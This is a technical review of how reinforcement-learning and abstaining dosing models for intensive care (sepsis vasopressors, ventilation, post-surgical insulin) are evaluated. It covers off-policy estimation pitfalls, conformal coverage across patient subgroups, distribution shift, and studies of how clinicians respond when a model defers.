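A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every patient state. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of patients treated under another one, here the clinicians' own. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the main method, importance sampling. It gives each patient's history a weight

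w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of choosing treatment a in state s, μ(a|s) is the clinicians' probability, and T is the number of decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

If the new policy always recommends one specific dose, a patient's history counts only if the clinician gave the recommended dose at every decision. With 20 decisions and 80% agreement on each, about 1.2% of histories match (0.8²⁰), or 58 patients out of 5,000. A policy that assigns probabilities to doses uses more of the histories, but a few can dominate the estimate. If it gives a 90% probability to doses that clinicians chose half the time, each match multiplies a history's weight by 1.8, and 20 matches multiply it by about 127,000.

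The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how severe this problem is. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give a similarly precise estimate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor and a second model picks among them. On a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival), the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The test set had 500 patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight.

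The interval looks precise partly because it leaves out the uncertainty from refitting the models. One of the comparison policies scored 1.14, higher than the score for every patient surviving. Even a network trained to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of only 2.46, because small differences multiply over a stay. Pei and colleagues say their estimates are not changes in mortality.

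Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does not need matching histories. Developers train a model to predict future reward from a patient's state and dose, then average its predictions for the doses the new policy would choose. If clinicians rarely gave those doses, the predictions are extrapolations. Doubly robust methods, which Pei and colleagues used for the figures above, combine FQE with importance weights.

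Gottesman and colleagues tried several of these methods on the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis and could not reliably distinguish a learned policy from the clinicians' policy, random treatment or no treatment. An estimate based on a fitted model gave the learned policy a score of about 70, although even a policy with no deaths would score only about 50 unless it also shortened stays.

The estimate also depends on the reward. If the reward is survival, a dangerous hour of low blood pressure doesn't lower it as long as the patient lives. A bad policy can even score well because of how reward and overlap interact. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, so their histories don't match the policy and get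 weights near zero. Many of the patients who died were in this group, so their deaths drop out of the average. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

### Evaluating one decision at a time

The overlap rule is easier to evaluate than a policy for a whole stay. Its outcome is the MAP an hour later, so the team can treat each decision as a separate case and doesn't need 20 matches in a row. Abstaining also makes complete histories more likely to match, if the team assumes that clinicians would do after an abstention what they did in the records. A model that recommends a dose in 8 of 20 decisions, with an 80% chance of matching the recorded dose each time, matches 17% of complete histories, compared with 1.2% if it recommends a dose in all 20.

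The team still has to weight the matching decisions. Suppose the model recommends a lower dose in 400 recorded decisions, and clinicians gave that dose in 100 of them. Ninety of these were in stable patients, for whom clinicians lowered the dose half the time, and two of the 90 fell below 60 mmHg. The other ten were in less stable patients, for whom clinicians lowered it one time in 20, and two of these also fell below 60. The raw rate is 4%. Weighting each decision by the inverse of its probability gives

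(2 × 2 + 2 × 20) / (90 × 2 + 10 × 20) = 44/380 = 11.6%

The weighted figure is higher because about half of the patients who would receive the recommendation are in the less stable group. But the effective sample size is only 33, and the weights correct only for differences that staff recorded.

Developers can improve the overlap by limiting what the model may recommend. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) allows only sepsis treatments that clinicians had some estimated chance of giving in the same state, and still reports the effective sample size. Overlap can also be good when the policy is close to ordinary practice, so the records generally provide the most evidence about policies that would change care the least. For example, *DOLCE* (2025) evaluated a rule for whether to give a vasopressor, based on MAP and heart rate, and had an effective sample size of 13,676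 out of 16,043.

### ConformalDQN: ventilator settings

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2025) combines conformal prediction with reinforcement learning. Its model, ConformalDQN, recommends the size of each breath, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, each at one of seven levels, for 343 possible combinations.

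One part of the model estimates the long-term value of each combination, and another estimates how likely clinicians were to choose it for a patient in that state. The conformal score is 1 minus this probability. At the chosen error level of 0.15, the method produces a set of combinations that should include the clinicians' choice at least 85% of the time. The model recommends the combination in the set with the highest estimated value.

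The guarantee therefore concerns what clinicians do, not patient outcomes. The filter would pass a harmful setting that clinicians use often and reject a safer one that they seldom use. Excluding rare settings may still be a sensible precaution, because the value estimates are least reliable for them.

ConformalDQN doesn't abstain. If no combination is likely enough to pass its filter, it drops the filter and recommends the combination with the highest estimated value among all 343. This can happen with an unfamiliar patient, for whom the model may spread its probabilities thinly (an even spread would give each combination 0.3%). An abstention rule would make no recommendation in these cases, when the model is most uncertain.

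Eghbali and colleagues used the records of 29,270 ventilated patients from one Boston hospital and kept 5,854 of them for testing. The reward was +1 for surviving 90 days and −1 for dying, with smaller intermediate rewards for improvement. They estimated each policy's value with fitted Q evaluation (FQE), then converted it to a survival rate using the observed survival of patients with similar values.

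| Policy | Estimated 90-day survival |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 74.9% |
| DeepVent, an earlier ventilation model | 81.7% |
| ConformalDQN | 83.9% |

Nine more survivors for every 100 ventilated patients would be a very large benefit, but no patient received the recommended settings. The conversion also assumes that a given value corresponds to the same chance of survival under a new policy as under the clinicians' policy. Eghbali and colleagues add that low values correlated with death (a coefficient of −0.56). This shows that the model gives lower values to sicker patients, which it would do even if its recommended settings made no difference to them.

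ConformalDQN was also tested on patients with unusual measurements. Its average value estimate stayed below 1, the highest possible return, whereas an ordinary model's exceeded it. This rules out one obvious error, but an estimate below 1 can still be wrong. The article lists the frequency of unsafe settings among its measures, but the results show only which settings each policy chose, not how often ConformalDQN would injure a patient's lungs.

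### GLUCOSE: insulin after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a model that recommends an hourly insulin dose on the first day after surgery. GLUCOSE learns the whole distribution of future reward for each dose, whereas most reinforcement learning models estimate only the average. Its training penalises doses that are rare in the data.

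This is closer to a prediction interval, but the distribution is of total reward, not blood glucose. The article describes no rule that blocks a dose when the lower end of the distribution is poor. GLUCOSE never abstains, and its only fixed limit is a maximum of 10 units an hour.

The reward is highest (+0.2) when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL (7.8 to 10.0 mmol/L). It falls to −1 just below 70 mg/dL and at 220 mg/dL, and only a small penalty for large doses can take it lower. A glucose of 30 mg/dL, which can injure the brain, therefore counts the same as 220 mg/dL, which is unlikely to do much harm in an hour. This means the average reward can improve even if severe hypoglycaemia becomes more common.

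Desman and colleagues trained the model on 5,228 patients from Boston and tested it on 920 others. The model's return, estimated by FQE, was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. But they had trained 200 models and chosen the one that did best on those same 920 patients, so this result is probably too favourable. In 649 patients from a database of many American hospitals, the model's return was −0.63 and the clinicians' was −1.02, a much smaller gap.

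Desman and colleagues excluded 4,838 patients from the second group's database because the records of insulin or other drugs were unclear, leaving about 12%. GLUCOSE recommended similar doses for most of the excluded patients, but without reliable insulin records nobody could estimate how those doses would have worked. They also excluded patients in both databases who died within 24 hours, although a bedside system would have had to advise on those patients.

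Glucose stayed in range most often when clinicians' doses matched GLUCOSE's doses. That is weak evidence, because doses may match most often in patients whose glucose is already stable and who need little insulin.

The study also had two endocrinologists write ideal doses for 20 patients, using the full record, including what happened later. In the ten Boston patients, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the ideal ones by an average of 0.9 units an hour, and the treating clinicians' doses by 1.97. In the other ten, the differences were 1.90 for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians. Two other specialists, who didn't know where each set of doses came from, rated those from GLUCOSE at least as safe as the human ones.

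This is reasonable evidence that the doses look sensible to experts, but it can't show how often they would cause harm. About 7.6% of the Boston patients had a glucose below 70 mg/dL, so a sample of 20 would include one or two such patients. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* announced that GLUCOSE had matched or outperformed clinicians in keeping blood sugar within a safe range, but the model had not controlled anyone's blood sugar. Desman and colleagues call for silent use followed by a prospective trial.

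### Virtual patients, silent running and trials

A simulator, such as the virtual patients used to test STAR, can produce an outcome for any dose, including doses clinicians never gave. The results depend on the simulator's equations, and if the model uses the same equations, both will have the same errors. A team should first give each virtual patient the doses the real patient received and check whether the simulator reproduces the recorded pressures. It should then test the rule on a simulator built by someone else. Simulators can also expose poor off-policy estimates, as Frost and colleagues' experiment with insulin models did.

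In silent running, the model receives live data and calculates its recommendations, but staff don't see them. This reveals faults that cleaned research data may not show, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour late or an infusion pump that stops sending data. It also gives a realistic estimate of how often the system would recommend a treatment rather than abstain.

While the model runs silently, the team can have it produce an interval for whatever dose the clinician gives, then compare that interval with the outcome an hour later. This tests the intervals in every decision with a recorded outcome, but only for doses that clinicians chose. The team still can't observe the outcome of a recommendation that nobody followed. If clinicians happened to give the recommended dose 20% of the time, 1,000 silent recommendations would provide about 200 direct tests, mostly in patients whose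 treatment everyone agrees on.

Only a prospective trial can show what happens when staff see the recommendations and act on them. With the usual 80% power, a trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group to detect a drop from 4% to 2% in the share of patients who have dangerous episodes. Detecting a drop in mortality from 30% to 27% would take about 3,500 in each group. A first trial can therefore test whether the rule prevents low blood pressure, but will probably be too small to show whether the rule saves lives. It should still record deaths, since MAP is only a proxy.

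### When abstention removes the wrong cases

Researchers can test abstention directly on diagnoses because, unlike the effect of a dose, a diagnosis is available for every patient. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested abstention on 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Their main model, MedFuse, combines hospital records with chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

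The model abstained on the predictions with the highest entropy. For a yes-or-no condition with predicted probability p, entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Rejecting uncertain cases should improve performance on the rest. But averaged over the 25 conditions, AUROC was 0.739 without abstention and 0.705 when averaged over increasingly strict abstention thresholds. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, it fell from 0.856 to 0.560. It rose for some common conditions, such as acute kidney failure (from 0.761 to 0.804).

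An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 80 have a condition. The model gives 100 patients a probability of 40%, and 40 of them have it. It gives the other 900 a probability of 4.4%, and 40 of them have it. The AUROC is 0.72. The model then abstains on the 100 patients at 40% because their entropy is higher. The remaining 900 all have the same score, so the AUROC drops to 0.50. Abstaining has removed the half of the ill patients to whom the model gave the higher probability, and the model confidently predicts that the other 40 don't have the condition.

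An average calibration score doesn't reveal this problem. Calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and in the example it is zero because 40% of the first group and 4.4% of the second are ill, as predicted. Yet the predicted probabilities averaged 78 percentage points below 100% for the 80 ill patients and about 7 points above zero for the 920 others. Added up over all patients, these errors cancel.

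MedFuse's average calibration error was 2.08 percentage points overall, but 49.20 among patients who had the condition being predicted and 8.86 among those who didn't. Lechuga López and colleagues call the difference between the two groups class-dependent miscalibration. Conditions with a larger error among the patients who had them also tended to have a lower AUROC with abstention.

They conclude that poor calibration causes abstention to fail. Poor calibration may be part of the cause, but the model in the example is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense and fails in the same way. A large error among ill patients can also mean that the model can't distinguish them from other patients, and adjusting its probabilities wouldn't fix that.

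Lechuga López and colleagues also retrained the model with loss up-weighting, which makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more. AUROC with abstention rose to 0.764, while AUROC without it barely changed (0.742). Overall calibration error grew from 2.08 to 4.88. The gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant, so they don't consider the problem solved.

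The study tested classification, so its results don't measure how well prediction intervals work for treatments. The overlap rule doesn't use entropy, but it too can look good on average while failing a particular group.

### How 95% coverage can hide 70% coverage

Suppose a team tests its blood pressure intervals on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have severe liver disease.

| Patients | Number | Outcomes inside the interval | Misses | Coverage |
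|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe liver disease | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 915 | 35 | 96.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Overall coverage is exactly on target, as expected from the conformal guarantee. But a patient with liver disease is eight times as likely as other patients to have an outcome outside the interval. If most of those outcomes are low pressures after a recommendation, the rule is unsafe for this group.

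A gap this large is easy to find if the team looks for it. Among 20 patients from the group, 95% coverage would give about one miss and 70% coverage about six. If the team investigates any group with four or more misses in 20, it would detect 70% coverage about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm for a group with 95% coverage under 2% of the time. Smaller gaps need more data, and the team would need about 150 patients from the group to distinguish 90% coverage from 95%.

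Off-policy estimates can hide the same problem. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that when records don't represent the population, an estimate gives some patients' results too much weight and others' too little.

### When patients, measurements or practice change

Distribution shift is a difference in patients or practices between the data used to build a model and the setting where it is used. The simplest kind is a change in the mix of patients, as when a hospital opens a liver unit. Overall coverage then falls even if coverage within each group stays the same. If patients with liver disease in the example rose from 5% to 30% of admissions, overall coverage would fall from 95% to about 88%.

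Missing measurements cause a less visible shift. Eghbali and colleagues kept variables that were missing up to 95% of the time, while Desman and colleagues dropped those missing more than 30% of the time. Both filled gaps by carrying the last value forward, so a lactate result from ten hours ago enters the model as if it were new. An old result may mean that the patient looked well, because staff tend to repeat the test when they are worried, but in another hospital it may mean that the laboratory closes at night.

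A team can delete measurements from complete records and see whether coverage falls. This is a useful stress test, but random deletion doesn't reproduce the reasons real measurements are missing. Outcomes can be missing too. Cases with no MAP recorded in the hour after a dose change drop out of the test, and some of those patients may have been having an emergency.

Changes in treatment practice are harder to correct, because they can alter the effect of a dose. In the running example, a cut in noradrenaline lowers the predicted MAP from 76 to 70, and 4.8% of such patients fall below 60. If the unit changes the other drugs it gives, the same cut might lower MAP to 66 on average, and 15.9% would then fall below 60, even though the patients' charts may look the same as before. GLUCOSE was trained on admissions between 2008 and 2019, so a hospital would have to check whether its insulin practice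 still resembles the practice of that period.

The model may also change how nurses give care. Nurses who trust its recommendations may lower doses they would once have left unchanged, or watch patients less closely afterwards.

### What each remedy can promise

| Remedy | What it can promise | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Group-wise calibration | Average coverage within each group the team has named | Coverage in groups nobody named, or after practice changes |
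| Weighting | Average coverage for a new mix of patients, if the weights are right | Coverage if the effect of a dose has changed, or for patients unlike any in the calibration set |
| Adaptive updating | A long-run miss rate close to the target, even during a shift | Safety at any particular hour or for any particular group |

In group-wise calibration, the team calculates a separate interval width for each group, which requires more data. Four hospitals, three age bands and two sexes make 24 groups, which would need 4,776 patients at 199 per group. A group with few calibration cases has the problem that Kladny and colleagues found in small calibration sets.

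Weighting counts a calibration patient more heavily if similar patients are more common in the new setting. Suppose 10% of 300 calibration patients are over 80, but 40% of a new hospital's patients are. Each older patient gets a weight of 4 and each younger one 0.67. The weighted set matches the new hospital's ages but has an effective sample size of only 150. The method assumes that patients of the same kind would respond to a dose in the same way at both hospitals.

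Adaptive updating changes the error level after each outcome. A common rule is

new level = old level + step × (0.05 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a step of 0.01, one miss lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.0405, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. After 19 successes, the level is back where it started. Over 10,000 decisions, the miss rate will be within about 1 percentage point of 5%, whatever happens to the patients. Over 1,000 decisions, it is only certain to be within about 10 points.

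The rule reacts only after a patient has had an outcome outside the interval. It also needs the outcome of the recommended dose, which is unavailable if the clinician chose another. If several misses push the level to zero, the interval becomes infinite and the model abstains on every case. It then gets no more outcomes from its own recommendations, so it keeps abstaining unless someone resets it.

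### Unequal abstention

Correcting coverage in one group can leave its members with fewer recommendations. Suppose two patients both have a predicted MAP of 74 on a lower dose, but the standard deviation is 6 in the first patient's group and 9 in the second's. With a one-sided error level of 0.05, the lower ends of their intervals are 64.1 and 59.2, and both intervals are correct. The model recommends the lower dose for the first patient and abstains for the second.

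The team could loosen the error level for the second group so that the model recommends treatment equally often in both groups, but the patient in the second group would then face a 6.0% risk of low pressure, compared with 1.0% in the first. A model generally cannot have both equal coverage and equal recommendation rates when one group is harder to predict than the other.

The team should find out why the interval is wider. If the hospital has few records of such patients, or measures their pressure less accurately, it can collect better data. If their pressure really is more erratic, abstaining is probably right, and the unit has to make sure these patients don't wait longer for a decision. The team should also publish the recommendation rate for each group, because an overall rate of 70% could combine a rate of 73% in a group of 900 patients with a rate of 43% in a group of 100.

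### A test list

A team can run these checks on old records, during silent running and again in a trial.

1. Fix the model, the dangerous range, the error level and the list of groups before opening the test data. Use patients from a later period than the training and calibration patients.
2. Keep only the decisions in which the model recommended a dose and the patient received it. Weight them by the inverse of the clinicians' probability of giving that dose, and report the effective sample size.
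3. Count misses on the dangerous side. If the danger is low pressure, a MAP above the interval isn't one of these misses. Record how far each patient's pressure fell and for how long.
4. Count them by subgroup, including age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis, other vasopressors and the age of the latest measurements.
5. Count them by dose, both the amount recommended and the size of the change. Combine neighbouring doses if there are too few cases, and mark any dose that clinicians almost never gave as untested.
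6. Count them by hour of stay. The first six hours of treatment need their own figure, because STAR's general forecast was least safe early on.
7. Count them by hospital, and leave each hospital out of training and calibration in turn to see how the rule does somewhere new.
8. Give the number of patients as well as the percentage for every count. No misses among 60 independent patients is still compatible with a true rate of 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.
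9. Report the abstention rate for the same groups, doses, hours and hospitals, along with the number of decisions whose outcome nobody recorded.

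## Planning what happens after the model abstains

The last check on that list counts abstentions but doesn't show how well clinicians decide afterwards. Developers usually simulate this by collecting the model's predictions and clinicians' unaided decisions on the same past cases, then using the model's answer where it gives one and the clinician's where it abstains. This assumes that clinicians who learn that the model has abstained will decide as they would without the model. The earlier totals of dangerous falls, with a clinician rate of 2% or 8%, also depend on this assumption.

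### What clinicians did when a model deferred

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids, so each case required three yes-or-no decisions.

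Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician treat three patients without a model, then six more with one. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores for those six patients and 134 to see only the scores likely to help. When a score was withheld, the display read "the model defers to you". Before continuing, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral gave no hint about whether the patient had the condition.

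The researchers knew the diagnoses and withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions themselves instead of using a real abstention rule. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. This design separates clinicians' reactions from the quality of the rule, but a real rule would withhold many more correct predictions. The table shows the results for the 28 withheld predictions.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
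|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions that were mostly wrong returned unneeded treatment to its level without a model, but missed treatment remained as common as when clinicians saw those predictions. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 11 more untreated after a deferral than without a model. That increase was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

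The comparison with no model has a weakness, because the three cases without a model always came first. Missed treatment rose by about the same amount in both groups, so tiredness or haste in the later cases may have contributed. A third group that worked without a model throughout would have shown whether they did.

The rise in false negatives occurred mostly among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice. Their false negative rate rose from 30% without a model to 43% with deferrals, and their accuracy fell from 64% to 55%. Among the 78 who had used one, the false negative rate rose from 35% to 37% and accuracy stayed at 61%. This suggests training could help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

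They offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though their understanding had been checked, or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The second explanation matters for a system that advises on both fluid and noradrenaline. If it recommends 250 mL of fluid and abstains on noradrenaline, a busy doctor may take the fluid as the whole plan.

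The participants read online vignettes with no time pressure, and about 95% of them worked in hospital medicine rather than intensive care. The model predicted diagnoses, not the outcome of a dose, and displayed no prediction intervals. The 11-point rise may therefore not apply to vasopressors, but a similar rise could change which error level is the better choice. In the earlier example with a clinician rate of 8%, abstaining on 500 of 1,000 proposals led to 42 dangerous falls, compared with 48 if the model never abstained. If abstaining raised the clinicians' rate by the same proportion as it raised missed treatments in the study, to 10.8%, the total would be 56.

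### How the wording of a deferral changes decisions

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, varied only the message people saw when a model deferred to them. They asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that the model had deferred, with one of four messages. The model was right about exactly half of the photographs.

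| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | About 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they were told the model had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, though they didn't measure how long anyone spent on a photograph.

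Showing people the model's predictions hurt their accuracy because the model tended to make errors on the same photographs that people found difficult. When the model was right, most people would have been right anyway, and seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. When the model was wrong, people were already guessing, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

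The deferral notice helped here, unlike in Jabbour and colleagues' study, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared the notice with no message in a task where people knew a model was involved, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared it with having no model at all. The wildlife task also involved only one yes-or-no question, so there were no other predictions on the screen to distract people. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their ranking of messages will hold for other tasks or for experts.

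An abstention can also affect how people respond to later recommendations. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. One group saw the message "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, those who had experienced abstentions accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among the other participants, acceptance was 68.1% with abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

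If senior doctors resemble the first group, abstaining might make them more willing to follow the remaining recommendations, which is good only if those recommendations are sound. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so accepting it was never a mistake. The comparison group also received two recommendations to switch from a good first choice to an alternative that was no better, which may have irritated the people most confident in their own judgement.

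The mix of deferred cases can also affect how accurately people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify galaxy images that a model had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy classified that type less accurately than people who saw a balanced mix. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers. An overlap rule will also produce an unbalanced mix, since most patients for whom it abstains would have tolerated the lower dose. A clinician's accuracy on an ordinary mix of patients may therefore not predict their accuracy on the deferred patients.

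### Doctors as a check on unsafe doses

If clinicians reliably caught dangerous recommendations, a model would have less need to abstain. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could change their prescription.

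The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion article, doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safety labels.

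Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations includes cases where doctors didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Doctors would therefore have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about six of them without asking anyone.

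These doses were extreme, and the doctors had no other patients to attend to. The recommendations an overlap rule withholds look much more ordinary. On any ward round, a doctor might order the noradrenaline cut from the running example. The dose itself wouldn't alert the doctor to the danger, so a unit can't count on staff to catch such recommendations if the model makes them.

The simulation didn't include abstentions, but it tracked where doctors looked, and the eye-tracking worked for 19 of them. They looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. If a model abstains because a reading seems unreliable, the display should therefore name the reading rather than rely on the doctor to find it.

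### Choosing what to display

The table shows how five designs handle the running example. The limit is 60 mmHg, and the predicted MAP is 58 to 82 after the proposed cut of 0.05 µg/kg/min, about 61 to 84 after a cut of 0.03, and 64 to 88 at the present dose.

| What the display shows | What staff may take it to mean | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The dose is fine, or the system is off | When nobody expected a recommendation |
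| "No recommendation" | The patient needs no change | When the model can't identify the reason |
| "No recommendation on a cut of 0.05. Predicted MAP 58 to 82, limit 60" | Nobody should lower the dose | When the model knows patients like this one |
| "The present dose and a cut of 0.03 both pass" | Other doses are forbidden | When coverage holds for every dose on the list |
| "Check the arterial line, then reassess" or "Ask the senior doctor" | Someone else will decide | When new information could change the result |

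**Silence** is the easiest option to build but the hardest to interpret, because a blank panel looks the same whether the model abstained, found nothing to change or lost its data feed. Withholding advice can still help people make better predictions. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on pretrial risk assessment, in which showing a risk score only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's own estimate led to better predictions than always showing it. But an intensive care patient's condition can change while staff work out whether the system is running, which isn't true of a defendant's file, so staff need to know that the model has evaluated the dose and abstained.

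Showing only "no recommendation" fixes that problem, but it resembles the message in Jabbour and colleagues' study, and clinicians may read it as "no treatment needed". Adding "You still need to decide on the noradrenaline dose" might prevent some missed decisions, but none of these experiments tested that wording.

**Naming the danger and showing the interval** lets clinicians apply what they know about the patient. For example, they may know that the patient's pressure always dips during turning and that the nurse has just finished. However, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a prediction set doesn't show which of its values are more likely. Given "58 to 82", one nurse might plan for 58 while another expects the middle value, 70. In the example, a pressure within 3 mmHg of 70 is about eight times as likely as one below 60.

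The display could instead give the risk, as "about 5 in 100 patients like this fall below 60". That is easier to use, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities, which a conformal interval doesn't supply. Hullman and colleagues also warn that people misread average coverage as a guarantee about the individual case. A label such as "95% certain" would encourage that mistake.

Bondi and colleagues' results are weak evidence against showing the interval, because their participants saw a one-word prediction from a model that was right half the time, whereas an interval shows how far the outcome may vary. The results do apply when the model abstains because the patient is unlike anyone in its training data. The interval is then too unreliable to show, so the screen should give only the reason, such as "Patient has a heart pump. The model has no data on similar patients."

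Showing only the risk of low blood pressure may frighten staff into leaving the dose high for hours. The message should also state the current dose and how long it has been unchanged, for instance "0.20 µg/kg/min, unchanged for four hours".

**Listing the doses that still pass** turns the abstention into a partial recommendation, as STAR does when it offers a smaller insulin dose. The best evidence for this approach comes from a computer game in which 1,600 people fought simulated wildfires (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*). At each step, an AI agent scored the possible actions, and the system allowed only those scoring close to the best. People with the narrowed choice did about 30% better than people playing alone and slightly better than the AI agent.

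*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared people doing classification tasks with no help, with a fixed-length list of possible answers, or with a conformal list that grew longer when the model was less certain. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so any difference between them would come from the information that the length conveys. The paper concludes that conformal lists improve decisions.

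Neither result transfers directly to drug doses. The game's players had to choose an action from the list, and the agent was much better at the game than they were. A doctor must be able to choose a dose outside the list, and nobody has shown that a dosing model is better than the doctor. The actions in the game were also selected by their expected score, which doesn't exclude a dangerous outcome. If the unit uses a list, the display should state that the model hasn't ruled out doses missing from the list.

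**Asking for a new measurement** makes sense only if the result could change the decision. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer case in which the prediction set contained three tumour subtypes. The set showed that one receptor's status was uncertain and that the patient needed another laboratory test before treatment. In the running example, suppose half of the patients with this chart have steady pressure (a standard deviation of 4 mmHg) and half have erratic pressure (8 mmHg), and that ten minutes of continuous readings would show which kind a patient has. If the pressure is steady, the interval would narrow to about 62 to 78, and the model could recommend the cut. If it is erratic, the interval would widen to about 54 to 86, and the nurse would know to be careful. If the scatter is the same in every patient, another reading would only delay the decision.

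Senior review adds a second person, who may have no more information than the first. In the simulation, junior doctors requested help in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%, but seniors stopped unsafe advice only slightly more often than juniors, and the difference wasn't significant. If every abstention triggers a call, the senior doctor will receive many calls about patients who are doing well. Requests for senior review are better reserved for cases where no dose passes, or where the nurse and the junior doctor disagree.

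### A night shift on noradrenaline

At 03:00 a nurse is looking after two patients, including the one in the running example, who weighs 80 kg and is on 0.20 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline. One junior doctor is covering the unit and the consultant is at home. The patient's MAP is 76 mmHg and the doctor has set a target of 65 to 70 mmHg, so the nurse wants to lower the dose. The model checks a cut of 0.05 µg/kg/min and abstains.

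When the model abstains, the system should alert the nurse first. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors usually set a target pressure and leave nurses to adjust the dose within a range, so a message sent only to the doctor would miss the person adjusting the dose. The doctor also needs to know if the decision is outside the nurse's range or if the model finds no acceptable dose.

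Until someone acts, the pump keeps running at 0.20, giving the patient another 16 µg of noradrenaline every minute. Continuing at this rate is itself a treatment decision. In this case it passes the model's check for the next hour, so the display should show that result separately from the abstention, with an expiry time.

One more hour at the present dose may be harmless, but the model can abstain again the next hour. If the dose stays the same until the ward round at 08:00, the patient will have received 1.2 mg more noradrenaline than after a cut at 03:00, even though each hourly decision to wait looked safe. In the trial by Endo and colleagues, more older patients died with the higher pressure target. That is a reason not to let repeated abstentions go unnoticed, although we can't tell from the trial what five extra hours would do. The unit could require the doctor to review the lower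 dose after two abstentions in a row.

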